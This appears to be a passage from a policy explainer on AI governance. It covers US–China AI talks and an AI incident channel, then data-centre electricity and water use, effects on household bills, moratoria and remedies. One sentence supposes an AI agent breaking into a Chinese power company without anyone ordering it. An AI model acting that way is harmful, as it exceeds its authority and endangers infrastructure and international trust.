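Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, calls large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026). If he is right, a narrow ban on superintelligence would have few drawbacks for now, because nobody could build it with current methods. A general slowdown would have much greater drawbacks, because it would also delay useful products. But AI can cause serious harm without human-level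 intelligence, as the break-ins of 2026 showed.

Another objection is that slowing AI down would concentrate power. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, complains in Freedom Bunker that Amodei would give officials a kill switch without explaining who would control them. He also expects the largest companies to write the rules in their own favour. Court review and published reasons for each decision could limit the danger from officials. But an unrestricted race may also concentrate power if the winner gains a large and lasting lead.

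### Talks between the United States and China

Trump and Chinese leader Xi Jinping agreed in Washington in September 2026 to set up a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements. The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and China called it the "AI Dialogue", but the commitments in the two statements are almost the same. The next exchange was due in November.

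On 10 November US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to share good practice in testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Nine days later Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. They agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, Bessent said in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This goes beyond a 2024 understanding between Xi and President Biden, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

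Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes China's official news agency as saying that Xi also urged the two countries to keep AI under human control. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that, on the same day, Trump told other leaders in Shenzhen he opposed global regulation that could restrain AI.

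Xi and Trump promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Nothing they have announced limits the training of AI models or lets either country inspect the other's data centres. It is unclear whether the Shenzhen meeting counted as the formal exchange due in November.

The incident channel could still prevent a dangerous mistake. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese power company, for example, U.S. officials could quickly explain that nobody had ordered an attack. But China would have to believe them, and the two governments have little trust in each other. Washington tightened its restrictions on AI chips days before the summit, and Beijing threatened countermeasures. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports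 that Trump and Xi expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

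## What is proposed about the electricity, water and land that data centres use?

Many American towns have voted to limit the data centres where AI is trained. Data centres became a leading political issue in 2026 partly because they are easy to see and to oppose. Residents can speak at a planning meeting or sign a petition against a building, whereas they have no vote on how a language model is designed.

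American household electricity prices rose more than twice as fast as inflation in 2025, after roughly keeping pace with it since 2019, according to T&D World's *Columbia Study*. NCEA's *Rising Electricity Rates*, a think-tank brief, cites polls in which the share of people blaming data centres for higher prices rose from 28% in summer 2025 to 53% a year later. Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) traces much of the opposition to data centres to Memphis, Tennessee, where Black-led groups challenged pollution from an xAI site and the lack of public oversight.

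### Global totals, local strain and single queries

Data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2024, or 1.5% of the world total, according to Down To Earth's *Energy demand for data centres to double by 2030, AI biggest driver*. The International Energy Agency's (IEA) *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that this grew by 17% in 2025, which implies about 485 TWh. The IEA's *Energy demand from AI* gives a central projection of 945 TWh for 2030, just under 3% of the world total.

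According to Carbon Brief's *Five charts that put data centre energy use and emissions into context*, data centres produce 0.5% of carbon dioxide emissions, rising to 1% by 2030 in the IEA's central scenario. These shares are hard to reconcile with the 12% chance of environmental catastrophe in the Delphi study, although the study's definition of catastrophe also included $100 billion in losses.

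AI's share of data centres' electricity use is uncertain because companies rarely publish what their servers are used for. Alex de Vries-Gao estimated in the journal *Joule* in 2025 that AI used up to a fifth of data centres' power and could approach half by the end of that year. The IEA expects electricity use at AI-focused data centres to triple by 2030 while the total for all data centres doubles, which would make the AI-focused centres' share one and a half times as large.

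Data centres use a small share of the world's electricity, but they can still overwhelm a local grid. Nearly half of American data-centre capacity is in five clusters, according to the IEA, and data centres use over 20% of Virginia's electricity. Zhou, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices*, modelled the Texas grid in 2030. Without new infrastructure, adding 5 gigawatts (GW) of demand at Childress, in the north-west, left about 540 times as much electricity demand unmet as adding it at Houston.

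Data centres' water use is also small nationally but can be large locally. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that American data centres consumed about 17 billion gallons for cooling in 2023, roughly 0.1% of what public suppliers withdraw. In The Dalles, a small city in Oregon, Google's data centres used more than a quarter of the city's water in 2021.

The energy used by a single query helps show how much one person's use matters. Google reported in August 2025 that the median text prompt to its Gemini apps used 0.24 watt-hours. Someone who sends 30 such prompts a day uses 2.6 kilowatt-hours (kWh) a year, which costs about 50 cents at American household prices. Even a billion of these prompts a day would use only about 0.02% of data centres' electricity. Training, video and AI agents can use far more energy than a short prompt, so the figure for a short prompt does not indicate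 total use.

### Do data centres raise household bills?

A new data centre can raise or lower other customers' bills. Suppose a power company has fixed costs of $100 million a year, mostly for wires and substations, and sells 1 billion kWh. It has to charge 10 cents per kWh to cover those costs. A data centre then buys another 250 million kWh a year. If the existing equipment can supply it, the charge falls to 8 cents. If the company has to spend another $50 million a year and charges everyone the same rate, the charge rises to 12 cents.

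Wholesale electricity prices can also rise. Grid operators use the cheapest power plants first, so they meet extra demand with more expensive ones, which set the price for every buyer.

Researchers have tried to measure the overall effect on households. Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026) compared states in *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* Two of them work for EPRI, a research institute funded largely by power companies. EconoTimes' *MIT Paper Estimates Data Centers Raised U.S. Residential Power Rates 2.1%* (2026) and Market Business News' *Data centors had different effects on industrial and household power prices* describe two studies of individual utilities, and the NCEA brief summarises a third.

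| Research | Period | Estimated effect on household prices |
|---|---|---|
| Watten and colleagues | 2015–2024 | 3.5% lower for each doubling of a state's data-centre capacity |
| MIT, in EconoTimes | 2010–2024 | 2.1% higher |
| Harvard and Pennsylvania, in Market Business News | 2020–2025 | 0.17 cents per kWh higher, about 4% of the observed rise |
| University of Southern California, in NCEA | 2015–2025 | 0.62% higher for each doubling of a utility's data-centre capacity |

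Comparing electricity prices in places with and without data centres is not enough to show the data centres' effect, because developers may choose places where power is cheap. Watten and colleagues therefore used the 1947 plan for America's interstate highways. Fibre-optic cables tend to follow the highways and attract data centres, so the plan helps predict where data centres are for reasons unrelated to today's electricity prices.

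The method has a weakness, because highways may also attract warehouses and factories that share the grid's fixed costs. The estimate is also imprecise, with a plausible range from 1.4% to 12.1% lower, and it was only half as large for 2019 to 2024. A simpler comparison within states found an effect close to zero.

The studies also disagree about which utilities' customers paid more. The MIT study found the largest increase, 5.6%, at investor-owned utilities and none at cooperatives. The University of Southern California study found an increase at cooperatives and municipal utilities but no significant effect at investor-owned utilities. The safest conclusion is that the average effect on past bills was small.

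Newer evidence is more worrying because spare capacity is running out. PJM, the largest American grid, serves 13 states and Washington, DC, and holds auctions that pay power plants to be available in future years. Carrier Management (2026) reports that the July 2026 auction was the third in a row to secure less supply than PJM needed. According to Utility Dive, PJM's independent monitor says data centres are responsible for $29.4 billion of the $63.6 billion in charges from the last four main auctions.

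Much of that money is for demand that does not yet exist. Utility Dive reports that data centres not yet built accounted for $6.2 billion of the $6.5 billion attributed to the industry in the December 2025 auction. If developers cancel some of those projects, customers will have paid for capacity they did not need.

Grid upgrades add to the cost. Kantra's *AI data centers leave households paying billions in grid costs* cites a Cornell University study of four grids, which found that data centres paid only 38% of the $8.25 billion in infrastructure costs linked to their growth in 2025. Utilities often divide such costs among customers by past consumption, and a new data centre has none. CBS News' *Rising energy costs from AI data centers land hardest on lower income* (2026) reports that households paid over $16 billion for upgrades, though their own growth accounted for under $3.5 billion.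 The excess of more than $12.5 billion is over twice the $5.13 billion in data centre costs that others paid, so data centres can't explain all of it.

In their main case, Zhou and colleagues estimate that Texas households would pay 1.64 cents more per kWh from May to October if developers build all 371 announced projects by 2030. A home that uses 1,000 kWh a month would pay $16.40 more a month. About two thirds of the increase would come from higher wholesale prices and the rest from transmission charges.

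### Which remedies reduce the harm, and which move it?

| Remedy | Who decides | What it can reduce | Where the harm may go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium on construction | Voters, councils, legislatures or governors | Local noise, land use and water use | Places without a moratorium |
| Pause on grid approvals | Grid operators and regulators | New demand on a whole grid | Other grids, or sites with their own gas plants |
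| Special tariffs for large users | Mostly state utility commissions | Other customers' share of upgrade costs | Back to data centres, but wholesale prices can still rise |
| On-site generation | The operator, subject to permits | Demand on power lines and wholesale markets | Neighbours, through air pollution |
| Disclosure rules | Legislatures and regulators | Nothing directly | Nowhere |
| Efficiency standards | Legislatures and regulators | Energy wasted per unit of computing | Water supplies, if cooling uses evaporation |

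### Moratoria and the November votes

The 40 local restrictions that voters approved on 3 November were often narrower than a ban. The most common kind caps a site's electrical demand, typically at 25 megawatts, and some measures last only 180 days, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). Other trackers give slightly different totals because they count different measures.

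Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* reports that over three quarters of voters in the Ohio cities of Urbana and Hubbard supported outright bans on data centres. One Kansas measure places a ten-year ban on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026). The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, which has fewer than a thousand residents.

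The elections also gave Texas a governor, Gina Hinojosa, who has called for an immediate moratorium. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown won a Senate seat after calling his opponent "the face of data centers", according to Fox 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026). It was a good year for Democrats, so neither result proves that data centres decided the race.

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, announced a one-year moratorium on data centres in July (Long and Webb, 2026, *‘I wouldn't call it panic’*). By December, a bill with stricter rules was on its way to her for signature, according to Dalban (2026, *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far*). KRWG's *New Mexico lawmakers draft data center ground rules for 2027 session* (2026) reports that New Mexico's governor-elect, Deb Haaland, has promised to pause large data centre projects on her first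 day in office until the state has rules for them.

So far, moratoria have had little effect on total construction. Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections* reports that more than 300 local bans had delayed only three projects, with 2.3 GW of capacity, while developers expected to open 38 GW by 2027. State laws often protect projects that already have approval.

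A local ban also does little to limit electricity bills if the developer builds elsewhere on the same grid. According to Kantra, customers in New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Ohio help pay for upgrades linked to data centres in Virginia. A pause on grid approvals, such as the one in Texas in August 2026, can address this better because it can cover a whole grid. But it gives developers a reason to build their own power plants instead of waiting.

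### Making operators pay

Watten and colleagues report that Kansas, Michigan and Delaware have pursued tariffs (a utility's schedules of prices and conditions) that require minimum bills or long contracts from very large users. These protect other customers if a data centre uses less power than it promised. They also limit secret discounts, which utilities competing for technology companies can fund by raising everyone else's prices, as Martin and Peskoe (2025) explain in *Extracting Profits from the Public*.

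Seven companies signed a voluntary White House pledge in March 2026 to pay for the power and grid upgrades their data centres need. A House committee voted 52–0 in July for a bill that would make state commissions consider ways to charge data centres their full costs, according to HEC Paris' *AI data centers amplify grid and energy price risks*, though the states could still reject the idea.

Charging operators for grid upgrades is fair, but Zhou and colleagues expect most of the increase to come through wholesale prices, which those charges don't address. PJM's monitor has proposed dealing with supply as well, by requiring new data centres to bring their own generation or buy power separately through 15-year contracts, BTW Media reports.

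### On-site power and flexible use

In the Texas model, building gas plants beside the data centres would cut the increase in household electricity prices from 1.64 to 0.92 cents per kWh. However, it would also move the pollution close to the people who live near the data centres, which is what people in Memphis objected to. The plants also have to be new, because when an operator takes power directly from an existing nuclear plant, less is left for everyone else and wholesale prices can rise (S&P Global, 2025).

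Using less power at peak times may be cheaper than building more plants. The Cornell researchers found that data centres could reduce the need for upgrades by cutting their use during 22 peak hours a year, or 0.25% of the time. Companies with sites in several regions could move some computing elsewhere for those hours. Regulators would need to check that this prevents new construction, because if the equipment already exists, a data centre that avoids peak charges only leaves other customers to pay a larger share of the same cost.

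### Disclosure and efficiency

Regulators often lack basic facts about data centres. In *Processing Power*, Kay, Reaser and Taylor (2026) found a reported power capacity for only about 67% of the American data centres in their dataset, and actual power use for none. Since 2024 the EU has required all but small data centres to report their energy and water use. Disclosure would help planners avoid paying to meet demand that never arrives, though it saves no electricity by itself.

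Efficiency standards usually limit the energy used for cooling and other overheads. Germany's 2023 Energy Efficiency Act required data centres opening from July 2026 to use no more than 1.2 kWh in total for each kWh that reaches the computers. Evaporative cooling makes such a target easier to meet but uses more water, so a standard for dry regions should limit both. Efficiency alone won't stop energy use from growing. The IEA reports that the energy needed per AI task is falling at an unprecedented rate, yet it expects total consumption to double.

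### The case for building

Supporters promise jobs, tax revenue and an advantage over China. The claim about local jobs is the weakest of these. Virginia's legislative audit commission reported in 2024 that building a typical data centre employs about 1,500 people at its peak, but running one takes only about 50. The Cornell estimate of 15,000 jobs per gigawatt covers the whole economy, and only 2,700 of those jobs are directly associated with data centres. Kay and colleagues cite research finding that state incentives attract data centres without a matching rise in local technology jobs.

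Tax revenue is a better argument for data centres, but the amount varies widely. The audit commission found that they supplied from less than 1% to 31% of local revenue in the five Virginia localities where the industry is established. Generous incentives can cancel this benefit. Kantra reports that Virginia's incentives generated $2 in workers' income for each dollar spent. At a 5% income tax rate, the state gets back 10 cents of that dollar and would have to recover the other 90 cents through other taxes. Legislators seem to be losing interest in subsidies. Bernard (2026), in *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge*, found that 11% of recent data-centre bills would introduce or increase incentives, compared with 32% in his earlier count.

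Competition with China depends on the whole country's computing power, so it is a poor reason for any one town to accept a data centre. If a town refuses, the project usually goes elsewhere in the United States. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed a nationwide pause on construction, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Maine Set to Become First State to Halt New AI Data Centers* (2026). Competition with China is a stronger argument against that pause because, although it would protect American households from further increases in demand, companies could respond by building abroad.
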